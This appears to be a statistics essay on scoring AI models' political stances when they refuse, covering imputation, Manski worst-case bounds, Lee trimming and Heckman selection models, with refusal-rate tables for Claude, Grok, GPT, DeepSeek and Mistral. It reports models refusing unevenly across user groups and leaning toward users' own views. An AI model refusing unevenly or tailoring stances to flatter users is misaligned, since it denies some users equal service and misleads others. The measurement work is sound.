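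Filling in refusals with a version's most common answer exaggerates the majority view when answers vary more. Suppose a version chooses option A in three draws, option B in two, and refuses in the other five. A makes up 60% of its answers, but filling in the refusals with A raises that share to 80%. If the next version answers all ten draws and chooses A six times, the evaluator would record a fall from 80% to 60%, even though both versions favour A to the same degree when they answer.

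### Recording refusal as a separate outcome

The last option is to give a refusal no stance score and report how often refusals occur. This requires no assumption about hidden stances. It suits someone who regards restraint as a value, because a change in restraint is then reported as a finding.

Anthropic's test of even-handedness scores refusals separately. It uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests across 150 topics, and a grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives three scores. The first, even-handedness, measures whether the tested model helps both sides with similar depth and quality. The second records whether a response acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third records whether the tested model refuses.

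| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Separate scores show whether a model is balanced because it helps both sides or because it helps neither. For example, Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 are about equally even-handed, but Opus refuses somewhat more. The refusal scores also seem fairly robust to the choice of grader. When Anthropic used GPT-5 instead, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.82.

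These refusal rates differ from the 92% that Timoneda found for Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion, but the studies also differ in the releases they tested, the tasks they set and how they defined refusal. Most of Anthropic's requests ask for help with a task, such as writing a persuasive essay, and only some ask for the model's opinion. In Anthropic's test, a balanced summary that gives no opinion can earn credit for acknowledging opposing perspectives, whereas Timoneda counts it as a refusal. Separately reported refusal rates are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies define refusal in the same way.

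An overall refusal rate also doesn't show which requests a model refused. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate and the lowest even-handedness score of the six models Anthropic tested. Uneven refusals might explain part of that low score, but we can't tell from the totals.

Kashif and colleagues tested whether common bias measures detect uneven refusals. Of their 720 responses about Americans and North Koreans, 154 were confirmed refusals, all from Llama 3.1. On prompts about how it would feel about someone, Llama refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). On prompts about what action to take, the ratio was 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07).

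Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which would remove this disparity. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and applied seven instruments: two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models used as judges. The table gives the results for the questions about feelings. A ratio above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

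| Instrument | Share of refusals flagged as biased | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 1.6% | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100% | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 14.3% | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral judge | 1.6% | 4.96 | 3.78 |
| Gemma 3 judge, 4.3 billion parameters | 85.7% | Near 1 | Near 1 |
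| Gemma 3 judge, 1 billion parameters | 98.4% | Near 1 | Near 1 |

North Koreans appeared better treated on Bias-Lexicon and with the Llama and Mistral judges when refusals were included. These instruments usually score a refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" at the harmless end of the scale, so the group with more refusals has more clean scores in its average. If every refusal counted as unbiased, the ratios would fall by about 14%, because 137 of 180 prompts about North Koreans received an answer, compared with 160 of 180 about Americans. The Llama judge's ratio fell by 15%.

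HurtLex is the only instrument whose ratio rose, because every refusal matched its list of hurtful words. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. With that entry removed, the ratio including refusals was 0.77, close to the original. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, so they couldn't distinguish between the groups.

The Llama judge came closest to detecting the problem. Across both sets of questions it flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those its explanation described the refusal itself as a form of unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Each judge received one response at a time, so it could not identify which group Llama refused more often.

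All the refusals came from one small model, so the study can't show how common such disparities are. Nationality may not be the only cause either, since prompts about North Korea could trigger refusals related to sanctions. But the problem with the instruments doesn't depend on the cause. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers, because even a judge that scored every response correctly would miss a disparity that appears only when sets of responses are compared. A change in refusal policy between two versions is such a disparity, so an evaluator can find it only by comparing the number of refusals from each version.

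## What can be concluded without guessing the refused answers?

An evaluator can find the lowest and highest possible means for the full set by scoring every refusal at the bottom of the scale, then at the top. This requires no assumption about why the model refused, because every missing score must lie somewhere on the scale, but the resulting range is often wide. Dropping refusals, scoring them at the midpoint or filling in a likely answer gives a single estimate of the full-set mean, but each method guesses what the model would have said.

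### Worst-case bounds for one version

Of the quantities that make up the full-set mean, only the refused mean is unknown. Setting it to the lowest possible score, and then to the highest, gives the worst-case bounds, where p is again the response rate:

lower bound = p × answered mean + (1 − p) × lowest score

upper bound = p × answered mean + (1 − p) × highest score

The distance between the upper and lower bounds is (1 − p) × (highest score − lowest score), or the refusal share times the length of the scale. If a model version refuses 20% of items on a scale from 0 to 10, its bounds are 2 points apart, whatever answers it gave to the other items.

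Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey used bounds of this kind in 1954 to assess nonresponse in the Kinsey report on sexual behavior. The economist Charles Manski later built a general theory around them. His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) opens with missing outcomes. A quantity is "partially identified" when the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, analyze data from an American survey that tried to recruit 6,812 young people in 1979. By 1991, the survey lacked the employment status of 18.4% of them. Of the rest, 78.0% had jobs. The share of the whole sample with jobs was therefore between 63.6%, if none of the missing people worked, and 82.0%, if all of them did.

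The same arithmetic can show what a published estimate implies about the missing people. The survey's official weights, meant to correct for nonresponse, give an employment rate of 79.6%. That rate is right only if 86.7% of the missing people had jobs, well above the rate among respondents. But Horowitz and Manski cite research finding that people who dropped out of the survey had worked less than those who stayed. An evaluator can check any estimate of a model's full-set mean the same way, by solving for the refused mean and judging whether it is believable.

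### Worst-case bounds for a change

The largest possible rise between two versions occurs if the old version's mean is at its lower bound and the new version's is at its upper bound. The largest possible fall is the reverse. The widths of the two versions' bounds therefore add:

width for the change = (old refusal share + new refusal share) × length of the scale

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 22.1% in June. Their questions were multiple-choice, but if a yes/no item had the same response rates over many draws, with yes scored 1 and no scored 0, the bounds would be 0.024 wide for March and 0.779 wide for June. The bounds on the change would therefore be 0.803 wide.

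If 60% of the recorded answers were yes in both months, the share of yes among all answers, including the refused ones, would lie between 0.586 and 0.610 in March and between 0.133 and 0.912 in June. The change could then be anything from −0.477 to +0.326.

Even with bounds this wide, the evaluator can prove a change if the answers are lopsided enough. If 95% of the March answers and 50% of the June answers were yes, the March share would be at least 0.927 and the June share at most 0.890, so the share must have fallen by at least 3.7 percentage points. But with June's response rate, the evaluator could prove a fall only if more than about 80% of the March answers were yes, and a rise only if fewer than about 20% were.

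These bounds also assume that the evaluator has labelled and scored every response correctly. Classification errors would widen them. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) allowed for both missing data and misclassification when they bounded poverty rates in ten European countries. They handled misclassification by setting an upper limit on the chance of wrongly classifying someone as poor or not poor. An evaluator could similarly assume that at most, say, 2% of yes/no answers are scored incorrectly.

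### Sampling error and Imbens–Manski intervals

An evaluator usually calculates the bounds from a sample of items or draws, so the bounds have sampling error. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% confidence interval, gives an interval that covers the whole range between the true bounds at least 95% of the time. Evaluators usually want to cover only the true mean, and a shorter interval is enough for that because the mean is a single point within the range.

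Guido Imbens and Manski worked out how much shorter in 2004. When the range is wide, the true mean can't be close to both ends at once, so sampling error can push at most one end past it. As Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, sets out the method, the interval runs from the lower bound minus C standard errors to the upper bound plus C standard errors, where C solves

Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

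Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. C is the usual 1.96 when the width is zero and falls towards 1.645 as the width grows.

If the June figures came from 1,506 different yes/no questions, drawn at random from a larger pool, with 60% yes among the answers, the standard errors of the two bounds would be about 0.009 and 0.007, and the Imbens–Manski interval would run from 0.118 to 0.924. Sampling error would add only about 0.03 to a range that is already 0.78 wide. Asking ten times as many questions would remove about two thirds of that 0.03 and leave the 0.78 unchanged. Horowitz and Manski likewise concluded about their survey that sampling error is a minor concern unless the sample is small or the response rate is close to 100%.

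### Mild assumptions that narrow the bounds

Evaluators who find the worst case too pessimistic can add an assumption weaker than missing at random (MAR). For example, they might assume that changing a question's wording affects how often a version answers but not its average stance. The average must then lie within the bounds for both wordings. If one wording gives bounds of 2 to 8 and the other gives 4 to 9, the average must be between 4 and 8.

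A different assumption specifies only the direction of a relationship. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper study variables for which the average outcome never falls as the variable increases. They had earlier used this assumption to bound the effect of schooling on wages. An evaluator might assume that a language model's average stance on abortion is at least as liberal with liberal users as with conservative ones.

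Suppose that, on a 0-to-10 scale, a model version answers conservatives 90% of the time, with a mean of 4, and liberals 20% of the time, with a mean of 8. The worst-case bounds on the overall mean are 3.6 to 4.6 for conservatives and 1.6 to 9.6 for liberals. If we assume that the liberals' mean is at least as high as the conservatives', the liberals' range shrinks to 3.6 to 9.6.

This assumption can fail, even though it seems safe because models are known for agreeing with their users. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Grok 4.3 argued against strong liberals. Its replies to their last statement of opinion averaged 3.49 on the 0-to-10 scale, more restrictive than its replies to any other group.

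Other mild-sounding assumptions don't narrow the bounds at all. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers language models that label items whose true labels nobody has observed. An evaluator would be in this position after asking a judge model to read each refusal and guess whether the hidden answer was yes or no. Suppose we know only that the judge guesses "yes" at least as often when the hidden answer is yes as when it is no. The true share of yes among the hidden answers could still be anything from 0 to 1, however many times we ask the judge, because a judge that guessed without reading the refusals would also meet this condition.

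Outside evidence of the judge's accuracy helps narrow the bounds. If the judge correctly labels at least a fraction a of the true yeses and a fraction b of the true noes, and labels a share w of all items as yes, then the true share of yeses lies between (w + b − 1) / b and w / a. For example, if the judge labels 60% of refusals as yes, and a and b are 0.9 and 0.8, the true share is between 50% and 67%. The June bounds would then be about 0.13 wide instead of 0.779.

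Finding a and b is difficult because nobody knows the stance behind a refusal. An evaluator could test the judge on items that the version answers in some draws and refuses in others, but the judge may be less accurate on items that the version always refuses.

### The commonly answered set

Worst-case bounds are wide because they cover questions that one or both versions declined. An evaluator can instead ask how the stance changed on the questions both versions would answer (the commonly answered set).

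If each version gives a single fixed response to every item, the evaluator can see which items both versions answer and compare the two means on those items directly. This comparison requires no bounds and no assumptions about the refusals.

Repeated draws make it harder to identify the set that both versions answer. Suppose the old version answers an item in four draws out of ten and the new version answers it in eight. Both versions answer the item, but the new version's extra answers may come from draws in which it reached a different view. Separate conversations raise the same problem, because each involves only one version and we can't observe whether the other would have answered at the same point.

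Statisticians sort such cases into principal strata, groups defined by what would happen under both conditions:

| Group | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly answered | Answers | Answers |
| Added | Refuses | Answers |
| Dropped | Answers | Refuses |
| Never answered | Refuses | Refuses |

An answer from the new version could belong to the first or second group, and an answer from the old version could belong to the first or third, so the evaluator can't tell which answers are in the commonly answered set.

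The idea applies more naturally to people than to sampled responses. A person who has a job after a training programme either would or would not have had one without it, but a response sampled from one model version has no obvious counterpart in another. The groups are easier to interpret when recorded factors, such as the item, the wording or the user's script, account for most of the variation in refusals.

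### Lee's trimming method

Lee developed a way to bound the difference within the commonly answered set while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised wages, and used a randomised trial that had offered places to only some applicants. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job. In the model setting, having a job corresponds to giving an answer, and the wage corresponds to the stance.

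The method needs two assumptions. The groups being compared must be alike apart from the condition, which random assignment ensures in a trial and identical scripts ensure for two versions. The second assumption, monotonicity, is that the condition changes answering in one direction only. If the new version answers more often, it must answer every conversation that the old version would have answered, so the dropped group is empty. The steps are then as follows:

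1. Find the response rate under each condition. Call the higher one q_high and the lower one q_low.
2. Calculate the surplus share, (q_high − q_low) / q_high. This is the fraction of the more responsive version's answers that the other version would have refused.
3. Leave the less responsive version's answers alone. Under monotonicity, they all belong to the commonly answered set.
4. Remove the surplus share from the top of the more responsive version's answers and take the mean of the rest. This is the lowest mean that its commonly answered responses could have.
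5. Put those answers back, remove the same share from the bottom, and take the mean again. This is the highest possible mean.
6. Compare each trimmed mean with the other version's mean.

Suppose each version has 100 conversations. The old version answers 40 of them, with a mean score of 4.5. The new version answers 50, with ten scores of 2, twenty of 5 and twenty of 8, for a mean of 5.6. Ten of the new version's answers, or 20%, are surplus. Removing ten of the 8s leaves a mean of 5.0, while removing the ten 2s leaves 6.5. The mean stance in the conversations that both versions answer therefore rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The worst-case bounds on the change in the full-set mean are −5.0 and +6.0.

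Lee proved that the same data and assumptions allow no tighter bounds. Four years after the Job Corps applicants entered the trial, 61% of those offered a place had wages on record, compared with 57% of the others, so Lee trimmed about 6.8% of the first group. The estimated effect on wages was between −1.9% and +9.3%. Worst-case bounds on the same data ran from about −75% to +80%, 14 times as wide.

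Lee bounds can be narrow even when most answers are missing, because the amount trimmed depends on the gap between the two groups' response rates. In week 90 of the trial, about 54% of people had no recorded wage, but that share was so similar in both groups that Lee's bounds were 4.2% and 4.3%.

Recorded facts about the answers, such as their topic, can narrow the bounds further. If half the answers on a list are 9s about abortion and half are 3s about tax, trimming the whole list from the top removes only 9s. But if the surplus share is the same on both topics and the evaluator trims within each, every answer removed matches the ones that remain on that topic, and the bounds shrink to a point. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the width of the bounds is proportional to the variation the recorded facts leave unexplained, when that variation is equally large throughout.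 An evaluator with repeated draws should therefore trim within each item, because many models give nearly the same answer to an item every time, and then average the results across items, weighting each item by its commonly answered share.

### Timoneda's bounds

Timoneda used Lee's method to compare what each system told users with the two extreme identities. The table gives the difference in mean stance on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number means each group heard answers closer to its own side. The response rates are for strong liberals and strong conservatives on abortion, and for strong supporters of independence and strong unionists on Catalonia.

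| System | Response rates | Trimmed | Lee bounds | 95% interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abortion* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 90%, 76% | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 3.27 to 3.93 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5%, 35% | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −0.92 to 5.95 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24%, 14% | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | 2.81 to 5.16 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| DeepSeek | 26%, 16% | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | 7.62 to 8.72 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
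| Mistral | 31%, 9% | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | 0.02 to 3.33 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| *Catalan independence* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 100%, 99% | 1% | 4.14 to 4.16 | 4.02 to 4.28 | 4.10 to 4.17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5%, 56% | 91% | −0.93 to 1.43 | −1.94 to 2.28 | −5.09 to 8.84 |
| DeepSeek | 68%, 71% | 4% | 8.03 to 8.14 | 7.91 to 8.27 | 2.46 to 8.64 |
| Mistral | 24%, 17% | 27% | 4.10 to 4.71 | 3.67 to 5.18 | −7.01 to 8.87 |

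The 95% intervals are Imbens–Manski intervals, with standard errors from resampling whole conversations. Gemma is missing because it never answered on either topic, and Claude is missing for Catalonia because it gave only five answers across the two groups.

DeepSeek's results on abortion show how much narrower the Lee bounds can be than bounds that let the missing answers take any value. With 74% of the answers to strong liberals missing, the liberals' full mean could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 9.5, and the conservatives' from about 0 to 8.4. The difference between them could therefore be anywhere from about −6.3 to +9.5. The Lee bounds keep all the conservatives' observed answers, which have a mean of 0.09, and trim 40% of the liberals'. The liberals' mean is then 7.86 if the highest answers are trimmed and 8.48 if the lowest are, which puts the difference between 7.77 and 8.39.

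The worst-case interval covers every conversation, while the Lee interval covers only the roughly 16% that DeepSeek would have answered whether the user was liberal or conservative. In that 16%, DeepSeek's answers to liberals and conservatives are nearly opposite. The Lee interval does not reduce the uncertainty about the answers DeepSeek would have given in the other 84%.

Claude's Lee bounds include zero because Claude answered strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals. Trimming 86% of the 48 answers it gave the conservatives leaves about seven. The 48 included both liberal and conservative positions, so the result depends on which seven remain. Keeping the most liberal ones makes Claude slightly more liberal with conservatives than with liberals, while keeping the most conservative ones makes it 4.57 points more conservative with conservatives, which is the usual direction.

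In an ordinary regression on Claude's 65 scored answers, Claude leaned towards the user's side (p = 0.009). That test accounts for chance but not for selection, and the Lee bounds suggest that selection could explain the whole result. Timoneda therefore treats the difference in which users Claude answers as the finding.

Bounds can be narrow even after heavy trimming. Timoneda trimmed Mistral's answers on abortion by 70%, and the bounds were only about a point apart, presumably because Mistral gave strong liberals much the same answer each time. Even so, the 95% interval only just excludes zero.

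### When a new release both opens and closes questions

Monotonicity is relatively easy to defend for the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, because every change between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was towards refusal. But a developer may well relax a refusal policy on some subjects and tighten it on others, which would violate monotonicity because both the added and dropped groups would have members.

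An evaluator can check for this by comparing response rates within each topic, user group and stage of the conversation. Timoneda's archived conversations with Grok 3 allow this comparison with Grok 4.3. The table shows the share of abortion conversations in which each release took a position.

| User's identity | First question: Grok 3 | First question: Grok 4.3 | Second press: Grok 3 | Second press: Grok 4.3 |
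|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 4% | 34% | 56% | 30% |
| Moderately liberal | 2% | 10% | 68% | 30% |
| Undecided | 0% | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| Moderately conservative | 0% | 14% | 40% | 62% |
| Strongly conservative | 0% | 2% | 4% | 32% |

At the first question, the response rate rose for every group, as monotonicity predicts. By the second press, it had risen for conservatives and fallen for liberals. Among moderate liberals, it fell from 34 conversations in 50 to 15 in 50, far more than chance would explain. Monotonicity therefore fails, because Grok 4.3 raised the response rate for some groups and lowered it for others.

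Lee's method can give narrow bounds that mean very little when the two releases answer in different conversations. At the second press, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 answered almost equally often, so the method would trim only two answers. The recorded mean fell from about 5.6 to 3.2, and the bounds would put the fall between roughly 2.2 and 2.5 points. But Grok 3's answers went mostly to liberals and Grok 4.3's mostly to conservatives, so the two sets come largely from different conversations.

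Lee suggests a check that would catch this. If two conditions have equal response rates and monotonicity holds, everyone who answers under one would also answer under the other, so the two sets of respondents should have the same recorded characteristics. Grok's two sets clearly differ. Passing the check would be weaker evidence for monotonicity than failing it is against, because different conversations can be answered under each condition without changing any recorded characteristic.

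Semenova found that monotonicity fails even in Job Corps, Lee's original application. Evaluators can instead let the direction of the effect on response differ between groups, as long as they can determine each group's direction from recorded facts. They then trim whichever condition has more answers in each group and combine the results, giving most weight to groups with many cases that would be answered under both conditions. With this change, Semenova put the programme's effect on wages in week 90 at 4.0% to 4.6%, slightly below the 4.9% from a replication of Lee's estimate.

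We can do a rough version of this for Grok with strong liberals at the second press. Grok 3 answered 28 of them with a mean of 9.18, and Grok 4.3 answered 15 with a mean of 3.93. Trimming 13 of Grok 3's answers leaves 15, which must average between 8.5 and 10 because no score can exceed 10. This implies a fall of between 4.5 and 6.1 points, before allowing for sampling error. It also assumes that Grok 4.3 answered no strong liberal at this stage whom Grok 3 would have refused. That is doubtful, because at the first question Grok 4.3 answered 17 strong liberals and Grok 3 answered two.

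Bounds can also be computed without assuming monotonicity. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that works when the two response rates add up to more than 100%, because the two sets of responses must then overlap. GPT-4's rates in March and June 2023 add up to 119.7%, so at least 19.7% of the questions were answered in both months. Most of the systems in Timoneda's abortion conversations answered far too rarely for this method, and only GPT-5.5 qualifies, with response rates of 90% and 76%.

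For cases where monotonicity is nearly true, *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces it with a version that need hold only approximately, which makes the bounds safer. The paper also proposes a symmetry assumption that narrows the bounds by ruling out the most extreme trimming, in which every surplus answer comes from one end of the scale. To use this assumption, an evaluator would need some reason to believe that a model's answers are symmetric.

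### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to show even the direction of a difference, which is roughly why Lee rejected them for Job Corps. Timoneda's regressions, for example, estimate how far a system's average stance moves with each of the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. If a system never answered, the estimate could be anything from −3 to +3. (The extremes occur when everyone on one side gets a 0 and everyone on the other gets a 10.) Gemma's bounds on abortion span that whole range. Claude's run from −2.55 to 2.59, so its 65 answers narrowed the range by only about 14%.

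The bounds are more informative when a model refuses less often. GPT-5.5's estimate on abortion was between 0.32 and 1.08, so it moved towards the user's side whatever its refused answers would have been. DeepSeek refused 35% of the time on Catalan independence, but its bounds of 0.69 to 2.44 still exclude zero. On vaccine safety, an extra topic scored by one judge, Gemma refused 47% of the time with strong sceptics and at most 5% of the time with anyone else, and its bounds were 0.38 to 1.36. Grok refused no one on that topic, so its estimate of 0.70 has no range due to refusals.

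The bounds are widest on contested topics, where an evaluator most wants an answer. Horowitz and Manski argue that such bounds are still worth reporting because they establish a "domain of consensus" among researchers who disagree about the missing data. Someone who thinks Claude conceals liberal views and someone who thinks it has no views can both accept that Claude's estimate lies between −2.55 and 2.59. Any narrower claim depends on an assumption that one of them may reject.

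The width formula also helps with planning. For the bounds on a change to be at most one point apart on a 0-to-10 scale, the two versions' refusal rates must add up to no more than 10%. An evaluator who expects much higher rates knows before collecting data that worst-case bounds will probably be too wide to detect a small shift.

### Does the commonly answered set leave out the hard questions?

The commonly answered set has a different weakness. It excludes the questions that the more reticent version declined, which tend to be the most contested. For instance, a comparison limited to what Claude Opus 4 answered in *MILLSTONE* would provide little information about views on sanctuary cities or reparations for slavery, even if the other version had answered every time.

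This makes a positive result more informative than a null one. If the stance moved within the commonly answered set, the model's stated positions changed on questions it answered both before and after, whereas if it stayed the same there, it may still have moved on the rest. Lee points out that no other group allows any comparison under these assumptions, because everyone outside it lacks an outcome under at least one condition. Conversations that get an answer from both versions are a natural place to study what users hear, but they may be close to irrelevant for studying what the model would say about abortion if pressed.

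The set can also be very small. Claude's Lee bounds on abortion apply to about 5% of conversations, so an evaluator should report the set's size with any result from it.

Each pair of versions also has its own set of questions that both answered, so the changes between successive releases may not add up to the change between the first and the last. Suppose half the questions on a list are about tax and half are about abortion. Versions A and C answer all of them, but version B, released between them, answers only the tax questions. If the stance on abortion rises by 4 points between A and C while the stance on tax stays the same, comparing A with B or B with C shows no change, but comparing A with C shows an average rise of 2 points across the list. An evaluator would miss this shift by comparing each release only with the previous one, but could find it by keeping A's answers and comparing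 them with C's.

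## Can a selection model recover the stance behind refusals?

A selection model gives a single estimate of the full-set mean, rather than the range given by worst-case bounds. It models the stance on each item together with the decision to answer, and allows the two to be related. If a version answers more readily when its stance is high, the selection model uses the strength of that relationship to estimate how far the answered mean is above the full-set mean. The best evidence about the relationship comes from changing a version's willingness to answer without changing its stance.

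### Two equations with correlated errors

The economist James Heckman developed the method in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers observe only for people who work. Applied to a language model, the first equation describes the stance on an item:

Y = xβ + ε

Here x stands for recorded facts such as the topic, β for their effects, and ε for everything else that affects the stance. This error term has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The second equation describes the tendency to answer:

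T = zγ + u

The version takes a position when T is above zero. Here z stands for the recorded facts that affect answering, γ for their effects, and u for everything else that affects answering, with a standard deviation of 1. Heckman's model assumes that both errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ.

If ρ is zero, the stances behind refusals are missing at random (MAR), and the evaluator needs only the first equation. If ρ is positive, the version tends to answer when its stance is higher than one would predict from the recorded facts, so the stances behind refusals are missing not at random (MNAR).

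Peter Diggle and Michael Kenward published a selection model for repeated measurements in 1994, with medical trials in mind. In their model, the chance that a patient drops out depends on earlier measurements and on the one the patient missed by dropping out. An evaluator who gives the same items to successive releases of a model has similar data, except that a later release may answer an item an earlier one refused, whereas patients who drop out usually don't return.

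### The inverse Mills ratio

The two equations give a formula for the error in the answered mean. With a defined as zγ, the version answers when u > −a, which happens with probability Φ(a), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a.

Because the errors are jointly normal, ε splits into a part proportional to u and a part unrelated to it:

ε = ρσu + v

Averaged over answered items, v is still zero, so the average of ε is ρσ times the average of u. The average of a standard normal variable above −a is φ(a) / Φ(a), where φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a. Therefore

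answered mean = xβ + ρσ × λ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It depends only on the response rate and grows as the version answers less often, from 0.11 at a response rate of 95% to 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection as an omitted-variable problem. Regressing the answered stances on x alone gives biased estimates because it leaves out λ. To correct this, the analyst first uses all the items to estimate how the chance of an answer depends on z, and calculates λ for each item. The analyst then regresses the answered stances on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the equation predicts the stance on any item, including a refused one.

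Analysts can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which is more precise if the assumptions hold. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) reports that the two-step method was partly a way to save money, since in 1976 it cost $15 in computer time, compared with $700 for maximum likelihood.

### Why the correction needs an exclusion restriction

Suppose an evaluator uses one prompt, records nothing else about the items, and finds a response rate of 40% and an answered mean of 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. At that response rate λ is 0.966, so

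6.5 = full-set mean + 0.966 × ρσ

This is one equation with two unknowns. The full-set mean is 6.5 if ρσ is 0, about 5.5 if ρσ is 1, and about 7.5 if ρσ is −1.

Maximum likelihood software may still report an estimate, because it assumes a bell curve and treats any lopsidedness in the answered stances as evidence about ρ. Molenberghs and colleagues warned about this spurious result, and it is a real risk with language models, whose stances on a scale from 0 to 10 often cluster at a few values.

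Recorded facts help less than one might expect. Suppose the evaluator rates how contested each item is, and this rating affects both the stance and the chance of an answer. The rating and λ then change together, and the regression can separate their effects only because λ follows a slight curve. As a goes from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, the response rate rises from 31% to 50% to 69%, and λ falls from 1.14 to 0.80 to 0.51. A straight line between the two ends would miss the middle value by less than 0.03. Even that small bend comes from the assumption of normal errors, so separating the two effects depends mostly on the distribution the analyst chose.

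An exclusion restriction avoids this problem. It is a variable that affects whether the version answers but not its stance, so it belongs only in the second equation. A common candidate in wage studies is whether a woman has young children, which affects whether she takes a job but perhaps not what an employer would pay her.

Toomet and Henningsen show in a simulation how well the method can work with such a variable. They generated 500 cases in which the two errors had a correlation of −0.7, then hid the outcomes of the 172 that the selection equation left out. The outcome equation had a true intercept of 0 and a true slope of 1. The selection model estimated an intercept of −0.0002 (standard error 0.13), a slope of 0.73 (standard error 0.16) and a correlation of −0.54. All the true values were inside the 95% intervals, while an ordinary regression line fitted to the visible cases was clearly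 too low. But the simulation was built with normal errors and a valid exclusion restriction, and an evaluator can't assume either.

Without a good exclusion restriction, the correction may make estimates worse. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, surveyed simulation studies and found that when λ nearly duplicates the other variables, a plain regression on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple methods. *Is the Magic Still There?* reports that criminologists have often misapplied the two-step correction, for example by using it for yes/no outcomes, which are also common in surveys of model values.

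### Assigning the encouragement at random

Good exclusion restrictions are rare in surveys of people, because most things that make someone willing to answer are also related to their opinions. An evaluator of language models can create one, for example by adding a sentence to a random half of the items saying that a direct answer is welcome. Random assignment makes the two halves alike apart from chance, so the full-set mean should be the same in both, as long as the added sentence doesn't change the model's stance.

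Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Plain prompt | Encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 40% | 80% |
| Answered mean | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Inverse Mills ratio | 0.966 | 0.350 |

There are now two equations for the two unknowns:

6.5 = full-set mean + 0.966 × ρσ

5.9 = full-set mean + 0.350 × ρσ

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 = 0.616 × ρσ, so ρσ is about 0.974. The full-set mean is then 5.9 − 0.350 × 0.974, or about 5.56. The version is apparently more likely to answer when its stance is high. Pooling all the answers would have given a mean of 6.1.

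The estimate implies that σ is at least 0.974, because a correlation can't exceed 1. If the version's stances varied much less than that from item to item, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

The estimate depends on both the data and the assumed bell curve. Under the model, encouragement only adds answers, so the 40% of items answered under the plain prompt would also be answered under the encouraging prompt. The encouraging prompt's answers average 5.9 overall, so the additional 40% must average 5.3. No prompt got an answer on the last 20%, and the model extrapolates a mean of 4.2 for them from the decline between the first two groups. If the stances on those items could be anything from 0 to 10, the full-set mean would be between 4.7 and 6.7.

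With 80% answering, the shape of the curve used to extrapolate hardly matters. If the average stance fell in a straight line from the items the version is most willing to answer to those it is least willing to answer, the estimate would be 5.60 instead of 5.56. But if the response rates were 5% and 15%, with the same answered means, the full-set mean would be 4.1 under the normal model and 0.8 under the straight line. Most of the systems in Timoneda's abortion conversations answered roughly a quarter of the time or less, so the estimate from a selection model fitted to them would depend largely on the analyst's choice of curve.

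### When the prompt also moves the stance

The estimate fails if the encouraging sentence changes the version's stances as well as whether it answers, and prompt wording often does shift stances. Suppose refusals have nothing to do with stance, the true full-set mean under the plain prompt is 6.5, and the encouraging sentence doubles the response rate but also lowers every stance by 0.6. The evaluator would record the same response rates and answered means as before and would report a full-set mean of 5.56, even though the uncorrected answered mean of 6.5 was right.

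The error of 0.94 is larger than the shift that caused it. Write λ₁ for the ratio under the plain prompt and λ₂ for the ratio under the encouraging one. If the encouraging prompt moves every stance by s, then

error in the estimated full-set mean = s × λ₁ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

In the example, the multiplier is 0.966 / 0.616, or 1.57. If the encouragement raised the response rate only from 40% to 50%, the multiplier would be nearly 6, and a shift of 0.1 would cause an error of almost 0.6. A weak encouragement magnifies sampling error for the same reason. A prompt with a large effect on the response rate would reduce both problems, though a forceful prompt may also be more likely to move the stance.

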